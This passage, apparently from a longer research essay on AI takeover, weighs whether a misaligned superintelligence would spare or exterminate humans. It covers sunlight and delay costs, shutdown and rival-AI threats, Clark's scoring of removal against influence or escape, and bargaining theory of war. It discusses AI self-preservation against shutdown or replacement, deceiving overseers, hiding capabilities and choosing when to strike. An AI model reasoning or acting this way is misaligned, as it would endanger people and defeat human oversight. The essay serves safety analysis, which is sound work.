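Heat also limits how much industry an AI would want on Earth. If it used anything close to the Sun's full output here, the heat would ruin its own machines along with everything else. An ambitious AI would have to move most of its industry into space eventually, so sparing humans would mostly mean moving sooner or building more carefully at the start.

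### What it would cost to spare humans

This is why the published estimates measure the AI's loss mainly as a delay. Suppose an AI's industry doubles every month, and protecting the human habitat forces it to start with half as much. It then needs one month to reach the size it would otherwise have started at, and it stays one month behind from then on. Losing half of Earth's industry would be an enormous sacrifice at the time, but a one-month delay matters little to an AI that plans to spread through billions of galaxies.

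Christiano guesses that keeping Earth livable would slow an AI down by something more like a month than a year. He estimates that killing humans could increase an AI's resources by between one part in a trillion and one part in a billion. Ryan Greenblatt, in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, estimates that the delay would probably be less than a month and very likely less than a year. He expects the delay to reduce the resources the AIs could eventually reach by well under a billionth. Neither derives the delay from a detailed model of industrial growth, and Greenblatt describes his notes as low-effort.

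How much an AI would lose from a given delay is easier to check. The expansion of the universe carries galaxies out of reach every year, so an AI that sets out later can get to fewer of them. According to Ord (2020), in *The Precipice*, the loss is about one part in five billion a year. He was explaining why humanity needn't rush to develop intergalactic travel, but the arithmetic also applies to an AI. The region that a signal sent from Earth today could ever reach has a radius of about 16.5 billion light years, which shrinks by about one light year annually. In percentage terms, a sphere's volume shrinks three times as fast as its radius, so the yearly loss is about 3 parts in 16.5 billion, or one part in 5.5 billion.

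At Ord's rate, a month's delay loses about one part in 60 billion. Greenblatt's claim therefore holds easily, since losing a billionth would take a delay of five years. Christiano's lower figure of one part in a trillion corresponds to a delay of about 44 hours. Counting wasted starlight doesn't change these estimates much, because the Sun has roughly five billion years left to shine, so a year of its light is also about one part in five billion of what remains.

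Sunlight for Earth is a separate cost. Seen from the Sun, Earth is a disc with an area of πr², where r is its radius. The Sun's light spreads over a sphere with an area of 4πd², where d is Earth's distance from the Sun. Earth therefore intercepts

πr² / 4πd² = (6.4 × 10⁶ m)² / (4 × (1.5 × 10¹¹ m)²) ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰

of the Sun's output, or about one part in 2.2 billion. That is the minimum an AI would give up by leaving a gap in a Dyson sphere. The gap would have to follow Earth around its orbit, and in a swarm close to the Sun it would have to be larger than this figure suggests, because the Sun is much wider than Earth and light reaches us from all parts of it. Collectors further out could catch most of the light that went through the gap and missed Earth.

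A gap would not help if the AI wanted the Sun itself. *On Eating the Sun* points out that the Sun contains the vast majority of the mass within four light years of Earth, and that a computer's maximum theoretical speed depends on its energy, most of which is in the form of mass. An AI that dismantled the Sun would have to provide another source of light and heat if it wanted people to survive.

Keeping humans alive could still take only a small share of an AI's resources. Yudkowsky, in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024), notes that a human body runs on about 100 watts, so 800 gigawatts would power every human body. That is around one part in 200,000 of the sunlight that reaches Earth, although growing food and keeping people warm would take a good deal more. Greenblatt thinks that preserving Earth would take more resources than keeping people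 alive in shelters, and that shelters would take more than keeping people only as uploads (computer emulations of their brains). Uploads might take around a trillionth of the AI's resources, or less. So an AI that cared only a tiny bit about human survival might move people into a shelter and then boil the oceans.

### An impatient AI

These fractions assume that the AI is extraordinarily patient. Suppose instead that it values everything 1% less for each year it has to wait. A month's delay then costs it

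1 − 1/1.01^(1/12) ≈ 0.0008

or about 0.08% of everything it hopes to achieve. That is more than 800,000 times one billionth. For impatience to add only a billionth to the cost of a month's delay, the AI's discount rate would have to be about 0.0000012% a year, so that something had to be 58 million years away before it counted for half as much.

An impatient AI would also have less use for most of the universe. At a 1% discount rate, a galaxy it could reach in two million years is worth practically nothing to it. It would compare what it would lose by sparing humans with what it could build over the next few centuries, mostly in this solar system. Earth's factories and minerals would be a much larger share of that than of everything it could eventually reach.

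Greenblatt treats impatience as one of the main exceptions to his estimate, along with industrial races between AIs. He adds that impatience would also make takeover less likely. If seizing power would take years, an impatient AI would value it much less and would find a deal that offers something now more attractive. But we can't assume that a system whose goals nobody intended will be patient. The claim that keeping humans alive would take less than a billionth of an AI's resources depends at least as much on the AI's patience as on the amount of resources in space.

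### A small cost to an AI that does not care

Yudkowsky accepts that an AI would give up very little by leaving Earth its sunlight, but thinks this is irrelevant. He compares the AI to Bernard Arnault, a French billionaire with a fortune of $170 billion. Earth receives roughly the same fraction of the Sun's output as $77 is of that fortune, but Arnault doesn't send $77 to everyone who would like it. He could buy a $77 cookie, but we can infer almost nothing from his wealth about whether he wants to. Even if he gave away his whole fortune at random, $77 at a time, he could make only about two billion gifts, and there are far more things than that to spend the money on.

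Humans might not be able to trade with an AI for the sunlight they need. Comparative advantage shows that two countries can both gain from trade even when one of them is better at producing everything. But Yudkowsky argues that it doesn't show that anyone's labour is worth more than the land they live on. Working horses could still do useful work after the car was invented, but often not enough to pay for their hay. Humans would have to use Earth's sunlight to produce more for an AI than the AI could produce with it, and he sees no reason to expect that.

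Yudkowsky argues that developers wouldn't stop at an AI that wanted only a few gigawatts. In his example, if OpenAI built an AI that escaped into the woods with a small solar panel and bothered nobody, the company would call it a failure and build another one. He also argues that an AI with a hundred strange goals would probably have at least one that it could always serve slightly better by using more energy, and that this would be enough to make it want all of the Sun's energy. This partly answers Thorstad's point that some goals can be satisfied, because the AI would keep expanding if even one of its goals could not be. But an AI with that many goals would also be more likely to have one that involves humans, which could be good or bad for them.

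Christiano agrees that an AI doesn't have a reason to spare humanity just because doing so would take few of its resources. But he objects that when so few resources are at stake, even a slight preference for humans to survive, or for them to die, would outweigh them. In the notation of Benson-Tilsen and Soares, a patient AI with Δ at exactly zero takes the sunlight, while one that would give up a millionth of its resources for human survival leaves it alone.

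Soares replied that he meant to describe only an AI that is completely indifferent to humans, and that whether a real one would be is a separate question. With that restriction, his argument mostly works. An AI that cared only about something else, and could always get more of it by using more energy, would have no reason to hold back for our sake. But the argument then depends on complete indifference, which is a strong assumption about a system that learned most of what it knows from people. Still, a slight preference for keeping humans alive wouldn't guarantee our survival. Greenblatt points out that people and organizations are bad at acting on extremely small priorities, even those that take few resources, and an AI might be too.

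### If humans keep growing

So far the cost has been that of sparing humanity at roughly its present size, and an AI might worry more about what it could become. Balbi and Lingam give global energy use in 2022 as 180,000 terawatt-hours, an average of about 20 terawatts, and put its growth over the industrial era at about 2% a year. The Sun's output is about 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts. At half the historical rate, human energy use would grow like this:

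| Years of 1% growth | Human energy use (terawatts) | Share of the Sun's output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 1 in 19 trillion |
| 1,000 | 420,000 | 1 in 900 million |
| 2,000 | 8.8 billion | 1 in 43,000 |
| 3,000 | 180 trillion | about half |

If human energy use grew by 1% a year, it would match the Sun's entire output in about 3,070 years, or in a little over 1,500 years at 2%. That is soon for an AI that plans millions of years ahead. A growing humanity, unlike a static one, would eventually need more than any fixed share of the Sun's energy, so an AI that wanted that energy for itself would sooner or later be competing with people for it.

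Humans couldn't get anywhere near using all of the Sun's output while staying on Earth. By Balbi and Lingam's formula, 1% annual growth in energy use would cause 12 K of warming from waste heat after about 700 years, when people would still be using only one part in 18 billion of that output. They discuss several possible outcomes for a civilization in this position, including collapse, slower growth and expansion into space. Only the last would make humans serious rivals for the Sun. The growth would also be easy to see coming, because it would take three millennia at 1% a year. Energy use would double about every 70 years, so humanity would already be using half the Sun's output about 70 years before it used all of it.

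An AI that objected to this would have a reason to limit human growth, but that alone wouldn't be a reason to kill everyone. It could leave people Earth and its sunlight and stop them from building collectors around the Sun. The AI would then give up about one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's output, plus whatever it used for enforcement. A commenter on Soares's post reckons that even several superintelligent guards per person wouldn't need much energy compared with human metabolism. An energy limit should be easier to enforce than most rules, because anyone who used a noticeable fraction of the Sun's output would give off a matching amount of heat.

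People might well regard such a limit on their energy use as a catastrophe, because they would lose nearly everything humanity could have become and have no say in it. But they could go on living, and the AI would keep almost all of the energy it might have killed them for. The limit would do much less to stop them from building a rival AI.

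## Humans as a threat: when removal beats the other options

An AI with all the energy it could use might still have reason to worry about people, who could switch it off, change its goals, or build a second superintelligence that wanted something else. Killing everyone can look like the simplest solution because it would end all of these threats, but it could still be a poor choice if the attempt were likely to fail or would harm the AI's goals more than the threats themselves.

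### The power to switch an AI off

Like Omohundro's chess robot, an AI with almost any goal would have a reason to stop its developers from switching it off or retraining it with a different goal. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) suggests that a superintelligence could avoid shutdown by spreading copies of itself through the internet or persuading people to leave it plugged in, and neither involves killing anyone.

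In *The Veto Variable*, a preprint from August 2026, Aaron Kingsley Clark tries to quantify this danger. He proposes a framework for comparing an AI's options but provides no measurements to use in it. He starts with the veto discount, d, which is the loss an AI should expect from human intervention if it goes along with human control. If there is a 20% chance that people will intervene, and intervention would on average halve what the AI could otherwise achieve, the discount is 0.2 × 50%, or 10%.

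This is a pure loss only if the AI expects no benefit from being corrected. An AI might want to keep its overseers around if it expected them to catch its mistakes, or if it was unsure what its goal should be and took an attempt to switch it off as evidence that it was about to do something wrong. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues proved a result of this kind in a model called the off-switch game. Clark therefore limits his argument to AIs that treat their goals as settled and their overseers as a nuisance. He suspects that training usually produces such AIs, but he calls this a conjecture and admits that the evidence is mixed.

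A more patient AI would have a stronger motive to remove humans, because it has more future to lose if they shut it down. Clark cites theorems by Thornley showing that, under fairly mild conditions, agents will often try to control whether someone presses their shutdown button, even if they must give something up to do so, and that patient agents will give up more. In the argument about energy, by contrast, patience protected people because a month's delay would matter little to a patient AI.

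Very few people can switch off an AI. Clark puts the staff of all the leading laboratories and their regulators at around 20,000, or one person in 400,000. He calls this figure a rough stipulation and thinks far fewer of them have any real control over the switch. An AI that wanted to avoid shutdown could deceive these people or lock them out of its computers, and it would gain nothing directly from killing a farmer in Peru. If other people realized what was happening, they could cut off the electricity or bomb the data centres, but the people who threaten the AI would still be a small fraction of humanity.

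### The power to build a rival

A rival superintelligence would be a bigger problem. In *Instrumental Convergence*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a superintelligence would want to share the universe with as few others as possible. A rival might force it to divide the universe's resources, or might destroy it.

A patient AI would have far more at stake here than in the argument about energy. If sparing humanity took a billionth of its resources, losing half of them to a rival would be a loss 500 million times as large. Even a one in 500 million chance that people would build such a rival would then matter as much to the AI as the resources needed to spare them.

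This threat also has a deadline that the AI doesn't control. Yudkowsky and Soares think the deadline could force a young AI to act before it was ready. They add that several superintelligences that had agreed to share the universe would have the same motive, because none would want to divide it again with a newcomer.

Killing humans to prevent a rival AI makes sense only before the rival exists, because their deaths would not switch off one that was already running. Clark points out that by killing humanity, an AI facing such a rival would lose a possible ally. Before a rival exists, the AI could instead try to sabotage the few projects that might succeed in building one. Yudkowsky and Soares also consider permanently removing humanity's ability to build powerful AIs, or becoming so strong that no later superintelligence could cause even slight inconvenience. They aren't sure the latter is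 possible, because some attacks may always take substantial resources to defend against.

An AI could permanently remove humanity's ability to build AIs without exterminating humanity. Whether it would spare people depends partly on how hard they are to police.

### Policing people or killing them

In a footnote to *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares asks, "Why leave clever antagonists at your rear?" He thinks it would be easier for an AI to kill humans than to monitor them so pervasively that it could detect and stop any attempt to build a competing superintelligence, while clever people did their best to evade the monitoring.

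Carl Shulman, a researcher who has written widely on advanced AI, disagreed in the comments. He reckoned that several AI guards per person wouldn't need much energy and would use far less than a trillionth of an AI civilization's resources, even if they also ran the human habitat and its machinery. The guards would be copies of the secure AIs and robots that the civilization was already using everywhere else, so it wouldn't need to invent a special system.

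Each of them seems to be right about a different AI. An AI that has already won could easily power Shulman's guards, but one in the middle of a takeover might not be able to. As a rough estimate, suppose every person had ten guards, and each guard ran on a kilowatt, about as much as a powerful AI chip. Guarding eight billion people would take 80 terawatts. That is only about one part in five trillion of the Sun's output, a negligible share for an AI that had surrounded the Sun with solar collectors. But it is also four times as much energy as humanity uses now, so an AI still confined to Earth would need enormous resources to supply it. Guards as efficient as a human brain, which runs on about 20 watts, would bring the total down to 1.6 terawatts, or 8% of present human energy use.

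A hostile AI might not need to guard everyone, however. According to AI Impacts, the chips that run today's most advanced AIs come from one of the most complicated supply chains ever created, with only a few key companies at each step. The chips last about five to seven years. An AI that seized those companies' factories could let the remaining chips wear out, and would then have to watch a few industries rather than eight billion people.

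Watching the chip factories would stop people from building a rival AI only if a superintelligence needs a lot of hardware. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an AI that compresses itself until copies can run in unexpected places, such as a solar-powered trailer in a desert. If that is possible, people might eventually be able to run a rival the same way. So the case for killing everyone is stronger if superintelligence turns out to be easy to build on ordinary computers than if it always takes huge data centres.

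Extermination has one advantage over policing because it has to succeed only once, while policing would have to keep working for as long as there were people to police. But a comparison of the options also has to include what happens when they fail. The AI might be able to fix a lapse in policing, whereas people who survived an attempt to kill them all would do everything they could to destroy the AI.

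### Comparing the options

Clark's preprint is useful here because it treats killing as one option among several. He compares five:

| Option | What the AI does | What it gives up or risks |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance | Accepts human control | The full veto discount |
| Indispensability | Becomes so useful that people don't want to switch it off | Effort spent on being useful, and the chance that people build a substitute |
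| Influence | Negotiates, persuades or manipulates so that people are less likely to intervene | Time, and the chance that people catch it |
| Removal | Kills or disables the people who could intervene | Retaliation if it fails, and the loss of human labour and supplies if it succeeds |
| Independence | Builds its own infrastructure or copies itself beyond human reach | The cost of supplying itself, and the chance that people notice it leaving |

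He scores indispensability, influence and removal with the formula

R = qΔ − c − p(d′ − d)

where

- R is how much better the option is for the AI than compliance, which scores zero
- q is the probability that the option works
- Δ is what the AI gains if it works
- c is the cost of trying
- p is the probability that trying provokes an intervention that people would not otherwise have made
- d is the veto discount
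- d′ is the expected loss if people do intervene in response

The formula subtracts d from d′ because the AI already faced a loss of d under compliance, so only the difference is new.

For influence, Δ is the part of the veto discount that the AI eliminates. For removal, Δ = d − S, because success eliminates the whole discount, d, but the AI loses S, the contribution of human labour and supplies to its goal.

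An influence campaign can fail without anyone noticing, so q and p don't have to add up to 1. For removal, Clark assumes they roughly do, because people would probably notice an attempt to kill them.

Suppose an AI could achieve 100 points of its goal if nobody ever interfered, and the veto discount is 10, so that compliance gives it 90. These numbers and the ones below are only illustrative:

| Option | q | Δ | c | p | d′ | R |
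|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removal with S = 30, free and certain to work | 1 | −20 | 0 | 0 | 100 | −20 |
| Removal with S = 0 | 0.9 | 10 | 1 | 0.1 | 100 | −1 |
| Removal with S = 0 | 0.99 | 10 | 1 | 0.01 | 100 | 8 |
| Influence | 0.9 | 7 | 1 | 0.05 | 50 | 3.3 |

In the first row, the AI kills everyone without any cost or risk and still ends up worse off, because people were worth 30 points to it and threatened only 10. In the second, it no longer needs people at all, but a 90% chance of success is not good enough:

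0.9 × 10 − 1 − 0.1 × (100 − 10) = −1

Raising the chance of success to 99% improves the score by 9 points, and 8.1 of those come from the lower risk of retaliation. With these numbers, removal beats influence only if its chance of success is above 94%. If S is above 5.7, influence scores higher even when removal is certain to work, as long as attempting either one takes 1 point off its score.

The ranking depends on Clark's assumption that people notice every failed attempt. An AI might release a disease that died out and that everyone mistook for a natural outbreak. If half of all failures went unnoticed, removal with S = 0 and a 90% chance of success would score 3.5 and narrowly beat influence.

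In Clark's scoring, an AI that succeeds at independence recovers the entire veto discount without hurting anyone, but it must then supply everything that humans used to provide. If the odds and other deductions were the same as for influence, independence would score 6 minus a deduction for self-supply, so it would score higher than influence if that deduction were less than 2.7 points. For an AI whose goals really do include human welfare, Clark thinks independence is a more likely danger than removal, because such an AI could leave human control without making anybody's life worse.

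Clark checks the formula mainly by comparing it with how people and organizations behave. A boss can fire an employee, and a government client can cancel a contractor's contract. Employees and contractors hardly ever respond by killing the boss or the client, and the formula predicts this, because they would probably fail, would face severe punishment, and depend on the other side for nearly all their income. Instead, they often make themselves hard to replace, lobby, and control what the other side finds out. This suggests that an AI in a similar position would manipulate people long before it attacked them. The comparison is less reassuring about an AI in a very different position, and Clark doesn't claim that AIs will always be as weak or as dependent as employees.

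The formula also covers only a single decision. An AI could use influence for several years to make people less watchful while it became less dependent on them, and then kill them. Each step might be the best option at the time. The formula also omits binding agreements, which might leave both sides better off than any of the five options. Clark lists several other simplifications and says that nobody can yet measure the quantities that determine which option is best. But the formula does show that a motive to escape human control doesn't by itself make killing the best way to escape, and that S has a large effect on the answer.

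### What an AI would lose without people

For an AI that depended on today's economy, S would be close to everything. AI Impacts argues that killing all humans would be suicide for such an AI, because people run the power stations, replace broken parts and make the chips. The AI could try to learn these jobs first, but it would have to practise them to be sure it could do them, and people would notice an AI running its own chip factory much more easily than one lying about its goals. A commenter objected that AI Impacts' post makes little effort to solve these problems from the AI's point of view, and so misses obvious partial solutions. For instance, an AI could stockpile chips, which would give it a few more years to learn how to make them.

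Ajeya Cotra, who works at the AI evaluation organization METR, has proposed a threshold for when S would stop protecting people. In her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, she defines a self-sufficient AI population as one that could keep making more copies of itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died. This includes the robots, mines, factories and power stations the AIs would need. In January 2026, she thought such a population might exist within five years and was more likely than not to exist within ten.

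In the interview *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, the journalist Timothy B. Lee disagrees with Cotra and thinks this is far too soon. His median estimate is 50 years, with less than a 10% chance within 20 years and a 10–20% chance that it never happens. He expects the hard part to be building enough cheap, durable, dexterous robots. He also points out that much of what engineers know about running chip factories isn't written down. If everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared, leaving only the machines and the textbooks, he thinks the rest of humanity might take decades to restart production.

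Cotra replies that companies have strong reasons to train AIs on this kind of work, because chip production is a bottleneck. She also thinks that today's humanoid robots are limited mainly by their software rather than their hardware. If so, better AI would quickly make them much more useful. Neither Cotra nor Lee can point to a close precedent. Lee's examples, delivery robots and self-driving cars, are good evidence that machines spread slowly when people design and build them, but weaker evidence about what would happen once much smarter AIs designed them.

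An AI would not have to be self-sufficient to do without most people. Cotra asks whether it could get by with a thousand unskilled workers who wore cameras and earpieces and followed its instructions. Lee thinks it would need tens of millions, or possibly hundreds of millions, because many small jobs in many places still need a human. But even 100 million workers would be a little over 1% of humanity. The true number would be higher, because the workers would need food and other supplies and might not cooperate with an AI that had killed everyone else. Still, depending on human labour would give an AI much more reason to keep some people alive than to keep everyone alive.

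*Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) similarly argues that misalignment and a huge gap in strength don't guarantee a catastrophe, and looks for the conditions under which people could avoid one. The bleakest case it considers is a powerful AI with no long-term stake in humanity's future. In Clark's terms, S would then be close to zero.

People may themselves help an AI become independent of them. In the scenario AI 2027, the United States uses a superintelligent AI to industrialize quickly and build robots, without realizing that the AI is deceiving it. Once there are enough robots, the AI kills everyone with a biological weapon and carries on industrializing. The AI doesn't have to hide its preparations, because its growing independence looks like economic growth. This is an answer to the claim that people would notice an AI learning to run its own supply chain, since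 they might notice and be pleased.

The research organization RAND included the same condition in a 2025 study of how AI could cause human extinction. According to The Sociable's account of the study, an AI would need to be able to survive and operate without human maintainers. It would also need the objective of causing extinction, access to key physical systems, and the ability to persuade or deceive people. Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* objects that an AI already in control would be in no hurry, since it would have billions of years to meet these requirements. That is a good reason not to rely much on the difficulty of killing everyone quickly. But an AI so firmly in control would also have much less reason to fear people.

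### Is there a dangerous middle?

The argument that an AI would kill people because they are a threat is strongest for an AI of intermediate power, if it holds at all. People are a serious threat to a weak AI, but it needs them and would probably lose a fight with them. A very strong AI could kill them all, but they could hardly hurt it.

Clark's formula makes it possible to say what "in between" means. If full attainment is 100, people notice every failed attempt at removal, and a failed attempt costs the AI everything, his formula for removal simplifies to

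R = d − 100(1 − q) − qS − c

Removal is better than compliance only if the danger from people, d, is larger than the sum of the risk of failing, the expected loss of what people supply, and the cost of the attempt. These three all tend to shrink as an AI becomes more capable, but so does d. Here are three invented stages:

| Stage | d | Chance of failure | S | c | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 40 | 70% | 60 | 1 | −49 |
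| Middle | 10 | 2% | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| Very strong | 0.01 | 0.001% | 0 | 0.001 | 0.008 |

The very strong AI gains a little by killing everyone, but even a slight preference for keeping people alive would outweigh that gain. The AI of intermediate strength gains 5% of everything it could achieve, and it would have to care a great deal about people to give that up.

The table has a dangerous middle only because the chance of failure and S fall faster than d does, which might not happen. Building its own power stations and factories would make an AI less dependent on people, but would also make it harder for people to switch off. If d had fallen to 1 by the time S reached zero, removal would be worse than compliance unless it was at least 99% certain to work, even if the attempt itself caused the AI no losses. If shutdown were the only threat, the dangerous middle might be very short or not exist.

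The threat of a rival AI makes extermination more likely. An AI with its own factories might be safe from shutdown but still vulnerable to a second superintelligence. Clark's formula covers only the human veto, but the same arithmetic applies if d includes other losses that people might cause. If there is a 50% chance that people will build a rival that takes half of everything, the expected loss is 25 points. With S at zero and a cost of 1, killing everyone would then be better than doing nothing if it had more than a 76% chance of success. The AI would still have to prefer killing everyone to sabotaging the rival project, which would usually be easier and less likely to start a war with all of humanity.

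Christiano also thinks that relatively weak AIs are more dangerous in this respect. In his comment on *But why would the AI kill us?*, he says that killing most humans might be the easiest way for an AI to win a conflict, especially if it is weak. It might carry out threats it had made to get people to back down, or it might have no other reliable way to make them harmless. By "weak" he means weak for an AI capable of taking over, so these AIs belong in the middle row of the table rather than the first. A strong AI would have better options. He estimates that even a moderately advanced civilization could use much less than a trillionth of its resources to keep the chance of serious trouble from humans well below one in a billion.

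Greenblatt agrees in his notes for Redwood Research that less powerful AIs would probably kill a larger share of people in a takeover, because they would find it harder to be confident of winning otherwise. An AI that had won without gaining total dominance might also exterminate most people to hold on to power. But he adds that killing fewer people could help an AI keep human allies while it still needed them. If there were many rogue AIs, at least one would be more likely to gain from something like a pandemic, even if most did not.

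People could also become a threat by resisting an AI that had been ignoring them. Levin, replying to Greenblatt, doubts that people would passively let an AI's industry destroy the conditions they need to live. He thinks that if they saw that the oceans were going to boil, they would fight back with everything they had, and would either win early or give the AI a reason to exterminate them. He therefore expects a takeover to kill either relatively few people or nearly everyone. This is a good objection to treating incidental killing and extermination as separate dangers, because the first could lead to the second. But it applies mainly to an AI that people could still hurt, since a much stronger one would have little reason to do more than disarm them.

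Even an AI that no longer needed people but was still vulnerable might choose to wait rather than kill them. If it expected to be invulnerable in a year, it could go along with human control until then and accept a year's risk of shutdown. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a superintelligence would prefer faster plans, other things being equal, because less can go wrong in a week than in a century. But a rushed attempt at extermination is also more likely to fail, and waiting would let the AI become stronger and less dependent on people. The main reason not to wait would be that people were about to build a rival or strike first. The AI with the strongest motive to kill everyone would be one that no longer needed people, could not yet defend itself against another superintelligence, and expected them to build one soon in a place it could not find.

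## War, bargaining and trade between humans and AI

In the comparisons so far, the AI makes all the choices and people are one of the risks it faces. But people and AIs can also bargain with each other. If each side would lose a lot in a fight, both could do better by agreeing on who gets what. Countries are often in this position and sometimes go to war anyway. Political scientists have several explanations for this, and some could apply to humans and AIs.

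### Why war is a puzzle

War destroys things the two sides could have shared. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asks why rational leaders would ever choose it. In his example, two sides can either agree on how to divide $100 or fight over it. Fighting costs each side $20 and gives each a 50% chance of winning the whole $100, so war is worth $30 to each side (half of $100, minus $20). Neither should accept less than $30, but any split that gives each side more than $30 is better for both than war.

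More generally, suppose the whole prize is worth 1 and side A would win a war with probability p. Fighting would cost A an amount a and B an amount b. War is worth p − a to A and 1 − p − b to B, so both prefer a peaceful division that gives A any share between

p − a and p + b

Fearon calls the set of deals that both sides prefer to war the bargaining range. A stronger side gets a better deal, but a deal still exists. If an AI had a 90% chance of winning and each side would lose the equivalent of 5% of the prize by fighting, the AI would want at least 85% of the prize and people would settle for as little as 5%. Anyone arguing that an AI would exterminate humanity therefore has to explain why the two sides couldn't reach a deal, as well as why the AI would gain from killing people.

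One possible explanation for war is that some prizes can't be divided, such as a throne that only one prince can sit on. Fearon thinks that money or concessions on other issues could usually make up for this. He finds two other explanations more convincing: private information that each side has reason to misrepresent, and commitment problems.

If both sides were sure of winning, each would value war at $80, and no division of $100 could satisfy them both. They could try to compare their evidence, but each has a reason to bluff, and the truth may be dangerous to reveal. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05, Japan couldn't explain to Russia how it planned to win without making the plan less likely to work. An AI whose best weapon was a security flaw in the power grid would have the same problem, because people would fix the flaw once they learned of it.

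### What humans and AIs might misjudge

In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein applies Fearon's model to AIs with roughly human-level power whose goals conflict with ours. He thinks both of Fearon's explanations for war are especially likely to apply to such a conflict. The AIs wouldn't need a government, because a single system, a swarm of copies or a loose rebellion inside one country could each count as fighting a war under his definition.

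Humans and AIs would struggle to agree on who would win a war. They have never fought before, and nobody knows how to estimate an AI's chance of victory from its score on a multiple-choice test. Biological weapons don't affect software. AIs may also draw different conclusions from the same evidence. Goldstein adds that many people may still see AIs as docile tools and put their own chance of winning at 100%. In Fearon's example, leaders who believed this would demand at least $80. An AI that correctly put its chances at 50% would demand at least $30, so one side's overconfidence would be enough to rule out a deal.

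A war that began this way could still stop well short of extermination. Countries often limit their wars, and the economist Thomas Schelling argued that they do so with conspicuous stopping points such as a coastline or a ban on poison gas. Goldstein gives an example in which a limited war is worth 0.4 to each side and a total war only 0.1. A side that fights without limits against a restrained opponent gets 0.3, and the opponent gets nothing. Each side therefore prefers to hold back only if it expects the other to do the same.

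Humans and AIs at war may have few points at which both would stop escalating. An AI may have no civilians or cities that people could spare in exchange for the safety of their own, and its data centres may be in human cities. Goldstein suggests giving AIs a territory, perhaps in Antarctica, or publishing a "price list" that matches each human city to a cluster of computers. He also wants better measurements of what AIs can do and limits on how quickly their abilities grow. The territory would give AIs something to lose, but it could also give them the factories and power stations they would need to survive without people.

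### The advantage of shooting first

Fearon compares one kind of commitment problem to a standoff between two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but both would rather live in peace than have a gunfight. With no sheriff, neither can trust the other's promise to leave him alone. Repeated dealings don't help, because a man who trusts the wrong person may be killed the first time.

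In the $100 example, suppose that whoever attacks first has an 80% chance of winning. A surprise attack is worth $60, so each side would need at least $60 to leave the other alone, and $100 isn't enough for both. If attacking first gave only a 60% chance, each would need $40 and they could still make a deal. In general, no stable deal exists if striking first rather than second raises a side's chance of winning by more than the two sides' combined costs of fighting, measured as a share of the prize. Fearon doubts that this advantage often causes wars by itself. European leaders in 1914 believed that striking first gave a large advantage, but they had lived in peace with the same weapons until that summer.

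Humans and AIs could plausibly each gain a large advantage by striking first. People might easily shut down an AI that had not yet copied itself, while a cyberattack or an engineered disease would work best as a surprise. Hidden copies of the AI would make a sudden shutdown less useful to people and less threatening to the AI.

Schelling described how fear alone might start a fight. A householder with a gun goes downstairs at night and meets a burglar with a gun. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly, but each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to, or because he thinks the other expects him to. Schelling called this the reciprocal fear of surprise attack. Fearon notes that the political scientist Robert Powell has argued that such a spiral couldn't happen between rational adversaries. Even if Powell is right, his argument offers little reassurance here, because a new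 kind of machine and a frightened government may not act rationally.

Totschnig (2023), in *War or Peace Between Humanity and Artificial Intelligence*, complains that writers on AI risk have concentrated on AIs that carry out their instructions in unexpected ways, and have neglected the possibility that an AI would come to see people as a threat and deliberately try to eliminate them. That is a little unfair to Bostrom, who did say that humans might be threats. But how much an AI feared people would depend partly on how much people feared it, and a list of the AI's goals leaves out people's fear.

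### Fighting before the balance shifts

A side that expects to become weaker may attack while it still has a good chance of winning. Suppose there are two periods with a prize of 1 in each. If the sides fight in the first period, the winner gets both prizes, and fighting costs each side 0.1. A side that would win with probability 0.7 now expects

0.7 × 2 − 0.1 = 1.3

from war. If it keeps the peace, the most it can get in the first period is the whole prize. What it can get in the second depends on its chance of winning by then, because the stronger side won't accept less than it could get by fighting. If the declining side's chance falls to 0.3, its opponent could get 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6 from a war, which leaves at most 0.4.

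| Chance of winning later | Most that peace can offer | Value of war now | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1 + 0.4 = 1.4 | 1.3 | A deal exists |
| 0.1 | 1 + 0.2 = 1.2 | 1.3 | The declining side fights |

These figures assume the terms most favorable to the declining side that the rising side would accept. Fearon instead assumes that the rising side sets the terms and offers only what the declining side could get by fighting later. Peace is then worth at most 1.2 to the declining side, even if its chance of winning falls only to 0.3, so it fights now.

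War is wasteful in either case. Suppose the declining side got 0.7 of the prize in both periods and its opponent got 0.3. Their totals would be 1.4 and 0.6, compared with 1.3 and 0.5 if they went to war. But if the rising side's chance of winning grew to 0.9, it could get 0.8 by fighting in the second period and would have no reason to settle for 0.3. The declining side can foresee this. Fearon points out that it need only fear the terms it would later have to accept, even if it expects no attack.

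In his full model, the periods go on forever. Let p₁ be the rising side's chance of winning now, p₂ its chance later, and c the declining side's cost of fighting. Let δ, between 0 and 1, be how much the declining side values each period compared with the one before. It attacks if

δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)²

For a very patient side, δ is close to 1 and the right-hand side is close to zero, so almost any lasting decline in bargaining power is a reason to fight, because the decline is permanent and the losses from war occur only once. Patience would matter less if the war permanently ruined part of the prize, but in this argument, unlike the one about energy, patience makes an AI more dangerous.

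### Who is rising and who is declining?

Until AIs surpass humans, people are the declining side and so have a motive for a preventive attack, which could be as simple as shutting the AIs down. An AI that expected to grow stronger would usually prefer to wait, but if it knew that people had this motive, it would have reason to hide its abilities or strike first. Goldstein thinks the shift in power could be large and sudden, partly because AIs may help to build better AIs. He cites later work by Fearon which suggests that rational parties can often avoid war by bargaining when power shifts gradually, so a sudden shift is more dangerous.

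A particular AI could also stand to lose power while AIs in general gained it. If its developers planned to replace it next year with a model that had different goals, its best chance of getting what it wanted might be to act before it was replaced. People and the AI could then each believe that waiting would weaken their own position.

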